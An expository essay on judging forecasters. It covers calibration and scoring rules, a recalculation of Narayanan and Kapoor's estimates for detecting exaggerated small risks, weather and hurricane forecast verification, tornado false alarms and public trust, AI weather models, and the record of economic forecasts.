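Suppose an opponent controls the weather and knows the forecaster's method. If the method always gives a predictable number, the opponent can make it rain whenever that number is below 50% and keep the day dry otherwise, so the forecasts will never be calibrated. The forecaster can prevent this by choosing some forecasts at random, because the opponent then can't know those forecasts in advance.

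One simple method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and tallies how often rain followed each one. Suppose rain has followed the 30% forecasts too often and the 40% forecasts too seldom. The forecaster picks one of those two numbers at random, with probabilities that depend on how far off each tally is. Rain will improve the tally if the number is 40% and worsen it if the number is 30%, and a dry day will do the reverse. The opponent must choose the weather without knowing which number will come up, so neither choice can keep pushing the tallies further off. The forecaster can always find either a number whose tally is right or two neighbouring numbers with opposite errors, because rain can't fall too seldom after a forecast of 0% or too often after one of 100%. Over time the stated chances come close to the observed frequencies, and a finer set of numbers brings them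 closer.

Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. They also show that listeners can often correct for poor calibration. If it has rained on 40% of the days when a forecaster said 70%, a listener can read the next "70%" as 40%. Updating these corrections every day eventually removes the calibration error from the Brier score while preserving the forecaster's skill at separating rainy days from dry ones. The corrections require resolved forecasts, so a listener can't make them for someone whose predictions all concern 2100.

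Calibration has some value to people who act on forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that if people choose the best action for each calibrated forecast, then in the long run they could not have done better by responding to every forecast of "70%" in some other fixed way. But they might have done much better with a different forecaster.

### What a quiet period shows

Judging forecasters takes longer when the events are rare. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the next decade and another gives 1%, and the decade passes without one. The first forecaster gave a 90% chance to what happened and the second gave 99%, so the evidence favours the second by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. If they repeated their forecasts every decade, it would take 32 decades without a catastrophe for the odds to reach 20 to 1. Even if the true chance were 10% each decade,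 there would be a 73% chance of three decades in a row without a catastrophe.

Rarity is less of a problem when there are many similar cases. If one forecaster gave a 10% chance of a flood on each of many separate rivers and the other gave 1%, and 10% was right, the odds would reach 20 to 1 in favour of the forecaster who said 10% after about 21 rivers on average. If 1% was right, the odds would reach 20 to 1 in favour of the other forecaster after about 42. Each flood shifts the odds tenfold toward the forecaster who said 10%, so a chance flood can put that forecaster ahead even if 1% was right.

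Forecasts of human extinction can't be tested this way, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Any evidence people collect by waiting will therefore favour the lower number, even if the higher one is right. Someone who has said for ten years that AI will not wipe out humanity deserves only a little credit for those years, about in line with the 1.1 to 1 ratio above.

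### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that judging these forecasters by their records on other questions also fails. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true chance. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million.

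F is the better forecaster, but according to the paper, it would take about a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts to have a 95% chance that F's log score is better, and about a trillion (10¹²) for the Brier score. The paper concludes that overestimates of very small risks are impossible to detect in practice.

If G's minimum is ε (here 0.01), F and G differ only on the fraction ε of events whose true chance is below ε, and only slightly there. Across all events, F's expected lead is proportional to ε² by the log score and to ε³ by the Brier score. The luck of which events happen gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per question. To make that luck small compared with the lead, the number of questions has to grow as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives 10⁸ and 10¹².

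But Narayanan and Kapoor specify that F and G forecast "two different sets of events". Almost all of the luck in the comparison comes from that assumption. If F gets a set of questions with surprising outcomes and G doesn't, F's score suffers even though G would have given nearly all the same answers. When both answer the same questions, a surprise hurts them equally and cancels out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove this for the Brier score. If two forecasters give probabilities *b* and *p* for an event with true chance *q*, the variance of the difference between their scores is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². This is zero whenever they agree, as F and G do on 99% of questions.

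The correction below is a new calculation, not a published result. For an event with true chance *p* below ε, F's expected lead by the log score is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≈ *p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*

Averaging over all questions, including the 99% on which the lead is zero, gives ε²/4 per question. The variance of the difference comes to about ε²/4 as well. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected total lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation, if the total follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. That requires

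*N* ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000 questions

By the Brier score, the lead is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so *N* is about 8.1/ε², or 81,000.

| Score | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | about 100,000,000 | about 108,000 |
| Brier score | about 1,000,000,000,000 | about 81,000 |

The normal approximation is rough because only about 1,000 of the 108,000 questions have true chances under 1%, and only about five of those events would happen. With so few events, the distribution of the total score is skewed. Correcting for this raises the requirements to roughly 140,000 questions by the log score and 100,000 by the Brier score, still far below a hundred million and a trillion.

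Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% with someone who puts it at one in a million. If those two disagreed in the same way about many other events, and none of the events happened, about 300 events would be enough to favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1.

A bias toward dismissing small risks is as much a problem as one toward inflating them, because it is also hard to detect. A third forecaster might match F except for saying 0% whenever the true chance is below 1%. With the log score, one such event is enough to reveal the mistake, but it takes about 60,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Detecting the bias with the Brier score takes more than 200,000 questions, over twice as many as detecting G's. A good record on ordinary questions therefore doesn't rule out either bias.

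So Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion still holds, although the figure of a trillion does not. If the true chances were spread as they assume, a tournament with 100 questions would contain about one with a true chance below 1%, and the 350 forecasts that can reveal a lead of 0.02 would contain three or four. An organizer could cut the number needed to between 1,000 and 1,500 by asking only about rare events, but would have to know in advance which events were rare. Even then, a good record on those questions might not show skill at forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They wouldn't believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is such weak evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings.

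## Weather forecasts: daily checks that everyone can see

Weather forecasters build up a record of checked forecasts faster than almost anyone else. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, compares its forecasts with observations at about 120 sites around the UK, which gives it roughly 11,000 next-day temperature forecasts to score every three months. These amount to far fewer independent tests, because neighbouring sites share the same weather. The public can also make a rough check by stepping outside. If quick, visible checks create trust in any field, they should do so in weather forecasting.

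### How meteorologists keep score

The Met Office counts a temperature forecast as accurate if it is within 2°C of the observed temperature. The margin is five knots (about 6 mph) for wind speed and 22.5 degrees for wind direction. The Met Office (2026) published these results for March to May 2026:

| Share of forecasts that were accurate | One day ahead | Five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum temperature | 95% | 77% |
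| Minimum temperature | 86% | 59% |
| Wind speed | 90% | 81% |
| Wind direction | 89% | 63% |

Forecasts are noticeably less accurate when they look just four days further ahead, and accuracy falls much faster for some kinds of weather than for others. Someone who has learned to rely on the Met Office for tomorrow afternoon's temperature still knows little about how far to trust its forecast of frost next weekend.

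These percentages don't show how hard the weather was to predict. In a place where the temperature barely changes, a forecaster could score 95% by repeating yesterday's figure. Meteorologists therefore also measure skill, which is the improvement over a simple baseline. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe how the US National Hurricane Center does this. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict where the storm's centre will be at set times up to five days ahead. After the season, the staff reconstruct each storm's path and measure how far away each forecast was. They compare the average error with that of a model that knows how past storms behaved and how this one is moving, but nothing about the current state of the atmosphere:

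Skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In the 2025 Atlantic season, the official forecast's average error was 20 nautical miles (37 km) at 12 hours and 162 nautical miles (300 km) at five days. Its error was 52% smaller than the baseline's at 12 hours and 72% smaller at two days. The difference was probably smaller at 12 hours because a storm tends to keep its course for a few hours, which makes the baseline hard to beat at first.

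Forecasts have also improved a great deal. Cangialosi and colleagues report that errors in storm position have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades for forecasts one to three days ahead, and by 60–70% for forecasts four and five days ahead. According to the Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?*, its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. Few people would notice this improvement themselves, because it was gradual and hardly anyone remembers the forecasts of the 1990s.

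Rain probabilities need a different check, usually a reliability diagram, which NOAA's *Probability Verification* explains. Meteorologists sort the forecasts into bands ten percentage points wide and plot how often it rained after the forecasts in each band. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and in 1977 *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* reported that its forecasters' probabilities were reliable. Calibration gets worse at longer range, as accuracy does. The Weather Channel's rain forecasts from 2004 to 2006 were fairly well calibrated up to three days ahead and less so after that. The Hurricane Center's 2025 forecasts of whether a storm would form were well calibrated two days ahead, but in the seven-day outlook, storms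 formed somewhat more often than the lower probabilities implied.

Lay people can see whether it rained, but they can't easily tell whether a probability was right. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance. Someone who kept a diary would need to record about 130 of those days, on average, before the odds favoured 40% over 30% by 20 to 1. Without a diary, people are likely to notice only large errors, such as a downpour on a day that was supposed to be dry.

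### Who trusts the National Weather Service

Most Americans trust the National Weather Service. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a poll of 1,100 US adult citizens on 10–12 December 2025, 69% called it trustworthy or very trustworthy, and 3% called it untrustworthy or very untrustworthy. The rest chose neither (18%) or didn't know (10%). More than half (56%) said they check the forecast at least once a day, so they have many chances to compare it with the weather. Among weather app users, 91% called their app's forecasts very or somewhat accurate.

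Trust differed by party, though not as much as it does for many American institutions. Among Democrats, 83% called the Weather Service trustworthy, compared with 71% of Republicans and 56% of independents. Hardly anyone in any group called it untrustworthy (1% of Democrats, 3% of Republicans and 4% of independents).

YouGov also asked about the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, and 60% called it trustworthy, nine points below the Weather Service. Only 2% called NOAA untrustworthy, and most of the gap came from people who had no opinion of it (17%, against 10% for the Weather Service). The gap may show only that more people know what the Weather Service does, not that its daily forecasts earn it more trust.

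The poll therefore fits the claim that fast, visible feedback builds trust, but it can't show that feedback is the reason. People might trust the Weather Service because its forecasts are useful, or because it has nothing to sell them. Tornado warnings allow a better test, which is to find places where the Weather Service has a worse record and see whether people there trust it less.

### Tornado warnings that usually come to nothing

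The National Weather Service issues a tornado warning when its forecasters think a tornado is present or about to form. The warning covers a particular area for a limited time, and it counts as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there before it expires. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out this way:

False-alarm ratio = false alarms / (false alarms + hits)

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, put the average US false alarm ratio for tornado warnings at 75%, a figure from 2015. That isn't necessarily bad forecasting, because a missed tornado can do far more harm than an unnecessary trip to the basement. But if people judge warnings by their record, those who live where the ratio is highest should be the least willing to take shelter.

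Casualty figures suggest that people ignore tornado warnings more often where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held constant, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. However, they inferred that people ignored warnings from the casualties, without observing it directly, and places with many false alarms might be more dangerous for some reason that the analysis left out.

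For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in counties that had recently had a tornado or a tornado warning and asked what they had done. The calls covered 17 events from 2008 to 2010, and each round was finished within a month of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. They estimate that when the ratio is ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action are about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing are about 39% lower.

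Yet the respondents didn't seem to know that their county had a high false alarm ratio. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% of them answered 1 or 2, although the ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's answers, and the answers did not predict whether they took action.

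Lim and colleagues also found that people were unaware of the local record, but they found no effect on behaviour. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the false-alarm ratio people perceived did not correlate with the actual ratio in their county. Respondents thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Those who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to act, possibly because people who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms and also take the threat more seriously.

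In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical warning. They also compared the answers with the Service's archives and found that people's beliefs about accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes in their area.

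### Why the tornado studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because false alarms are hard to see. The Weather Service broadcasts its warnings by siren, television and phone, but Trainor and colleagues point out that it has no way of telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, and it does not actively publicize the annual false-alarm ratios. A family that comes out of the basement to find the house intact may not know whether a tornado touched down three miles away. Tornado warnings resolve within an hour or so, faster than tomorrow's rain forecast, but their outcomes are much less visible.

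People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. Someone in the first group could experience ten false alarms and still think well of the forecasters.

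The wording of the survey question may explain part of the gap between the actual and perceived records. Trainor and colleagues asked how *frequent* false alarms were, while the official ratio measures what *share* of warnings are false. If a county gets one warning a year and it is always false, the ratio is 100%, but a resident could reasonably say that false alarms are rare. This explanation applies less to the study by Lim and colleagues, which compared perceived ratios with actual ones.

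The link between trust and perceived accuracy could also run in either direction. Ripberger and colleagues interpret their results as showing that errors reduce trust. But Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers perceived fewer false alarms, regardless of the actual false alarm ratio, so trust may lead people to forgive or forget errors. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

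A record that people can't describe could still affect what they do, because they might stop reacting to sirens out of habit, without counting the failures. The link also might not be real. The 804 people in the telephone study came from only 17 events, so the comparison rests on at most 17 local ratios, and a few unusual counties could have produced the result. Only 11% of the sampled numbers led to a completed interview, and 31% of the respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution. Lim and colleagues had a larger sample but surveyed only one region, where counties may have differed too little for an effect to show. The casualty data cover the whole country over 19 years, so they are the best evidence that false alarms matter, but they don't show that distrust is the reason.

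An experiment can remove most of these problems by showing everyone the outcomes. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn did this with 354 psychology students, according to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The students acted as a company that keeps roads free of ice, using real forecasts from two cities in Washington State. Each night they decided whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. They had a virtual budget of $35,000 a month and could earn real prize money. Some received advice on when to salt.

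Students trusted the advice less, followed it less and made worse decisions when 38 of the 56 recommendations to salt roads were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, but the two false alarm rates differed only slightly. LeClerc and Joslyn called this the first evidence from a controlled experiment that they knew of that false alarms make people less likely to follow weather warnings.

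So false alarms can lower trust when people see every outcome and lose money by following bad advice. The photograph experiments described earlier gave a similar result, since people made good use of an adviser's record when they saw it for free. Outside the laboratory, most people don't see the record of tornado warnings, and their beliefs about the warnings bear little relation to it. Public trust in the Weather Service probably comes mainly from the daily forecasts, and people extend it to tornado warnings without checking whether the warnings are equally reliable. That trust may save lives, but it isn't warranted, because it doesn't come from carefully telling good forecasts from bad.

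Forecasters might also keep people's trust by giving probabilities. In the salting experiment, telling students the chance of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions more than reducing false alarms did. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood the likelihood of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, when it included a probability than when it showed only the outline of the warned area. But it is also harder for listeners to tell when a probability is wrong, so the extra trust is warranted only if someone keeps checking the forecasts against what happened.

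### The confidence gap for AI forecasts

A new kind of weather model offers another test. Conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from records of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. In August 2026 the Met Office published a survey of more than 6,000 UK adults about both. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports that about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40% for possible AI forecasts. About 78% thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45% for AI. TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI weather* gives somewhat higher totals for confidence (87.7% and 49.4%) but a similar gap.

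By most measures, AI models now forecast the weather more accurately than physics-based ones. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which many meteorologists regard as the leading forecasting centre, has run an AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AI model's errors are typically 5–15% smaller several days ahead. For rain, the AI model gains between half a day and a day, so its five-day forecast is about as good as a conventional forecast for four to four and a half days ahead. According to ECMWF, the second version of the AI model also predicts wave heights with errors about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's.

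AI models have begun to beat human experts at predicting the paths of hurricanes. In the 2025 Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the Hurricane Center's official forecasts from 12 hours to three days ahead. Its lead has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the model's five-day forecasts had errors as much as 30% smaller than the official ones across the Atlantic and the Pacific in the 2026 season up to 6 September.

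The results are less impressive for a storm's strength. In 2026, DeepMind's model has only matched the official forecasts. ECMWF's AI model had negative skill in 2025, meaning that a simple baseline would have done better. A coastal resident that year could reasonably have trusted its forecast of a hurricane's path, but not of its wind strength. In August 2026, ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the error to about a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms.

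People need forecasts to be consistent as well as accurate. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average error, but its predicted track jumped back and forth while the official one moved steadily east. According to Local 10, the Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that changes every six hours. However, ECMWF's technical advisers noted that machine-learning forecasts change less from one run to the next than physics-based ones do.

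Edward Pope, who led the Met Office study, favours the explanation that people in Britain doubt AI forecasts because they have no public record, not just because they are new. In the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, he describes a "rational scepticism" among people who have decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI ones. AI models do have a record, and ECMWF publishes its scores online, but hardly anyone outside meteorology reads them.

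The "don't know" answers partly support Pope. About a fifth of respondents said they didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1% said so of physics-based ones. Among people who gave an opinion, about 56% expected AI forecasts to be accurate, compared with 79% for physics-based ones. Leaving out the undecided shrinks the gap from 33 points to about 23. The remaining gap comes from people who had an opinion of AI forecasts without knowingly having seen any.

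Some of that view may be a reaction to the word "AI" more than to weather forecasting. Physics Today's *Developing trustworthy AI for weather and climate* notes that trust in an AI model depends on whether people believe it serves their interests, as well as on evidence that it works. It is also unlikely that 99% of British adults have formed an opinion of numerical physics models, so people asked about physics-based forecasts were probably thinking of the forecast they already use.

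The American poll also points to unfamiliarity. When YouGov asked whether human meteorologists or algorithms forecast the weather more reliably, 28% chose the humans and only 5% the algorithms, while 45% said they were equally accurate. But 65% of those polled get their forecasts from apps, and many apps, including the Met Office's, show figures straight from computer models with no meteorologist involved. People seem content with an algorithm's forecasts when they have used them for years and nobody describes them as an algorithm's.

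The survey can't show whether confidence depends on a forecast's record or on familiarity, because people who lack experience with AI forecasts have neither. The Met Office plans to repeat the survey, but if AI forecasts come into general use, people will gain familiarity and evidence at the same time. An experiment could separate the two by showing one group an AI model's scores without its daily forecasts, and another group the daily forecasts without any scores or a chance to compare them with the weather. If the record matters, confidence in the first group should rise when the scores are good and fall when they are bad. If familiarity is enough, confidence in the second group should rise even when the forecasts are poor.

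## Economic forecasts: regular scores and low trust

Economists publish forecasts regularly, and official statistics soon show how accurate they were. Most rich countries report inflation and unemployment every month and economic growth every quarter. The public has also had decades to get used to economic forecasts, unlike those from AI weather models. Yet people seem to trust economists less than meteorologists, which suggests that fast feedback is not enough to create trust. In *I know best*, Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva (2024) found that most Americans would not change a prediction about that month's economy even if nearly all expert economists disagreed with it. Whether that distrust is warranted depends partly on how good the forecasts are.

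### How economists keep score

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) checks how large the forecast errors are, whether they lean in one direction, and whether the forecasters could have done better with the information they had at the time. The usual measure of size is the root mean squared error (RMSE), calculated over *n* forecasts:

RMSE = √[(1/*n*) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²]

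Because the errors are squared, large misses count disproportionately. One error of four percentage points adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of one point.

Economic forecasts are harder to score than rain forecasts because the recorded outcome can change. Britain's inflation figures stay as first published, but statisticians revise the growth figures for years. The Bank of England therefore compares its growth forecasts with the figures available three years later, although the forecasts look better against the first figures.

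The Bank's forecasts are also conditional projections, which describe what would happen if certain conditions held. They assume, for example, that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the Bank's own policymakers expect something else. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its invitation. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), describes an unemployment forecast from February 2021 that assumed the government would let its pandemic furlough scheme expire, although most observers expected an extension. The government soon extended the scheme, and unemployment came in lower than forecast. The forecast was too high partly because the Bank's conventions didn't let it assume an extension.

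### Recessions that nobody predicted

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which the economy shrank, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%). Here is how the consensus, the average of private forecasters' figures, did as each year approached:

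| Date of forecast | Recessions predicted, out of 153 | False alarms | Average overestimate of growth in recession years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 4.8 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 2.0 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 0.4 |

Consensus forecasts made in April were right about whether there would be a recession the following year 88.1% of the time. Always predicting growth would have been right 88.3% of the time.

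The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better, predicting six of the 153 recessions by that April. Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) describes a longer count by Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting, in which the IMF had predicted only four of 469 downturns since 1988 by the spring of the year before each one.

These counts are a little unfair to the forecasters. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession may still publish a positive growth figure, because growth is the likelier outcome. A missed recession therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster saw no danger. But forecasters who saw danger should at least have lowered their figures, and in April of the year before a recession, their forecasts for the recession year were on average very close to their forecasts for all years.

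An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack the information to predict them, because they would lose more by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by being right, or because they are slow to give up their earlier views. Prakash Loungani told Bloomberg News that economists rarely lose their jobs for missing a downturn. Weather forecasters seem to have the opposite incentive, which may be why most of their tornado warnings are false alarms.

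There is also some evidence that forecasters react slowly to news. When the consensus moved by one percentage point, the next revision tended to move it about a third of a point further in the same direction. This pattern would not appear if forecasters took in all the news at once. It largely disappeared in recession years, when forecasters revised their figures faster, though still not fast enough. Forecasters also missed booms, which a fear of predicting bad news would not easily explain. An and colleagues think this makes a lack of information a more likely explanation than a lack of incentives.

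Economists have also predicted recessions that didn't come. Bernanke notes that many expected one in the United States in 2023, and that in November 2022 the Bank of England forecast a long, mild one.

### The inflation of 2021–23

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall towards the Bank's 2% target. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. The root-mean-square error of the Bank's one-year forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25.

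According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, the Bank at first assumed that the rise in inflation was temporary, probably because it relied too much on people continuing to expect low inflation. Energy prices also rose sharply, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. When Bank staff reran the August 2021 forecast with actual energy prices, the largest error shrank by about half. Other global shocks explained most of the rest, but they did not explain why inflation then stayed above the Bank's longer-range forecasts.

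Bernanke found that other forecasters had done about as badly. From the second quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, the RMSE of one-year inflation forecasts was 4.60 points for the Bank, 4.67 for the consensus of outside forecasters of British inflation, 4.99 for the European Central Bank and 3.07 for the Bank of Canada. Bernanke concluded that unusually large errors "were probably inevitable". But in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly, and that it could have used its run of growing errors in the same direction to improve its next forecasts.

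Forecasts can be badly wrong and still be better than the alternatives. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with two simple baselines. One repeats the latest inflation rate, and the other is a statistical model that uses only past inflation. Here are the average errors for 2019–23, in percentage points and ignoring their direction:

| Horizon | Bank of England | Latest rate repeated | Statistical model |
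|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.61 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| One year | 2.39 | 3.09 | 2.80 |
| Two years | 3.06 | 3.57 | 3.04 |
| Three years | 3.06 | 3.56 | 2.93 |

One year ahead, the Bank's error was 23% smaller than the error from repeating the latest rate. Two and three years ahead, its forecasts were no more accurate than the statistical model's. For comparison, the National Hurricane Center's errors two days ahead were 72% smaller than its baseline's.

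The Bank's lead is also hard to establish because Coroneo had only 20 quarters of data for this period. Whether the lead was statistically significant depended on how heavily the test penalized large errors. The 20 quarters were not independent tests either. A jump in gas prices can throw off four one-year forecasts in a row, and the correlation between one quarter's error and the next was 0.82. Economists get regular feedback, but each new score adds less information than an independent test would.

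The public may hear about a forecaster's errors without hearing how they compare with other forecasters' errors. In January 2026 the Bank reported that its forecasts had been at least as accurate as those of outside forecasters over the past decade, but that its inflation forecasts had been repeatedly too low since 2022. Eastern Eye's headline, *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*, mentioned only the errors.

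### Would you copy an economist's answer?

Agranov and colleagues tested how much 3,000 people, chosen to resemble the US population, trusted economists. In November 2020, each participant predicted whether unemployment would be higher or lower that month than in October, and whether inflation would rise or fall. A correct answer could earn $10. The government was due to publish the unemployment figure about two weeks later and the inflation figure in mid-December.

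The researchers then asked whether participants would switch if at least 90% of a group of experts chose the opposite answer. The experts were economists at the World Bank, the IMF, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. Other participants answered the same question about a 60% majority of experts, or about majorities of fellow participants of a similar age. Each version had 750 people. Here is the share who were willing to switch:

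| Who disagrees with the participant | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of experts | 24% | 34% |
| At least 60% of experts | 21% | 28% |
| At least 60% or 90% of peers | 14–16% | 14–16% |

People often distrust experts because they suspect them of having an agenda. The design largely removes that worry, because the experts were answering the same question for themselves rather than giving advice, at about the same time and with the same reward for being right. An economist who gave a false answer to make the government look good would only lose money. The refusals therefore suggest that participants doubted the economists' competence, at least if they believed the instructions.

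Participants' confidence in their own answers explains only a little of this. Among those with below-average confidence, 30% would follow a near-unanimous group of experts on unemployment and 41% on inflation.

Their refusal was not necessarily unreasonable. The median participant was 75% confident about unemployment, which means odds of 3 to 1. Suppose that when 90% of experts agree, they are right with probability *a*. If their errors are independent of the participant's, their disagreement changes the odds on the participant's answer to

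3 × (1 − *a*)/*a*

These odds fall below 1 to 1 when *a* is above 75%. Someone with median confidence who refused to switch was therefore acting as if near-unanimous experts are right less than 75% of the time. That could be a fair view of small monthly movements, which may be mostly noise. Most people who were only 50–60% confident also refused, which is harder to defend, since they should switch if the experts are right more than 60% of the time.

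Participants also responded similarly whether 60% or 90% of the experts disagreed with them. This makes some sense if economists tend to make the same mistakes. Bernanke reported a correlation of 0.97 between the Bank of England's errors in one-year inflation forecasts and those of outside forecasters, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

Participants in the experiment saw no track record, which is an important limit on what it can show about feedback. They may have refused because they remembered economists' mistakes, or because they knew nothing about economists' accuracy. The experiment included no other profession for comparison, so we can't tell whether the same people would have copied a meteorologist's answer about rain. The question also asked people whether they would change their minds, which some may dislike doing no matter who disagrees with them.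 The stakes were small, because the researchers paid the bonus to at most one participant in ten.

But the result does show that a promise of quick resolution is not enough. Participants knew official figures would settle both questions within weeks, and most still preferred their own guess. A follow-up could show half the participants how often such experts had been right about past monthly figures. If seeing a good record persuaded many more people to switch, the problem would be that people don't know the record. If it didn't, feedback would matter less than claimed.

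### Explanations for the distrust

Economists make their worst errors at the times people remember. Few people notice an accurate forecast of 2% growth, but a missed recession may be followed by lost jobs, and a missed surge in inflation by higher bills. This explanation supports the feedback claim, because checks should reduce trust in forecasters who fail them. But it doesn't show that the distrust is warranted at every horizon. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts for the current quarter had an RMSE of only 0.2 points in 2015–25, compared with about three times that for a simple statistical model. For unemployment, the simple model did much better than the Bank. People who distrust all economic forecasts because of a missed recession ignore these differences. They may also expect too much. Coroneo quotes the economist Victor Zarnowitz, who argued in 1991 that unrealistic expectations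 were a major reason for disappointment with forecasters.

The outcomes are also statistics, such as 0.3% economic growth, which people don't experience directly. Nordhaus and Rivers (2023), in *The People and the Experts*, found that only 38% of Americans knew the difference between monetary policy (such as interest rates) and fiscal policy (taxes and public spending), so few are likely to read a forecast evaluation. Bernanke found that even the Bank's fan charts, which show a range of possible outcomes, get little attention from the public. This supports a version of the claim in which feedback must be visible as well as fast.

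People may distrust economists for their errors, even though they can't see most outcomes, because they notice the large ones. A recession or 11% inflation is hard to miss, while small successes appear only in statistics. The record that the public sees could therefore be much worse than the full record. Weather forecasters have an advantage because a day after a bad forecast, they can make a good one that everyone can check.

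Politics may instead explain the low trust. Birdi, Lait and Cliffe report a 2019 YouGov poll of 1,641 people in Britain, conducted three years after the referendum on leaving the European Union. In the poll, 51% of Leave voters distrusted economists' opinions, compared with 23% of Remain voters. During the campaign, many economists had warned that leaving would damage the economy. One reader who commented on the poll recalled a warning of "an instant recession" that never came, and thought voters were right to be sceptical.

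That comment fits the feedback claim, since it describes a forecast that failed quickly and in public. But Leave and Remain voters had lived through the same three years, so the failure alone can't explain the 28-point gap between them. It may have mattered more to people the warning had already annoyed. Some Remain voters (28%) also said they had become more sceptical since the referendum, compared with 45% of Leave voters. These figures rely on people's own accounts of how their views changed.

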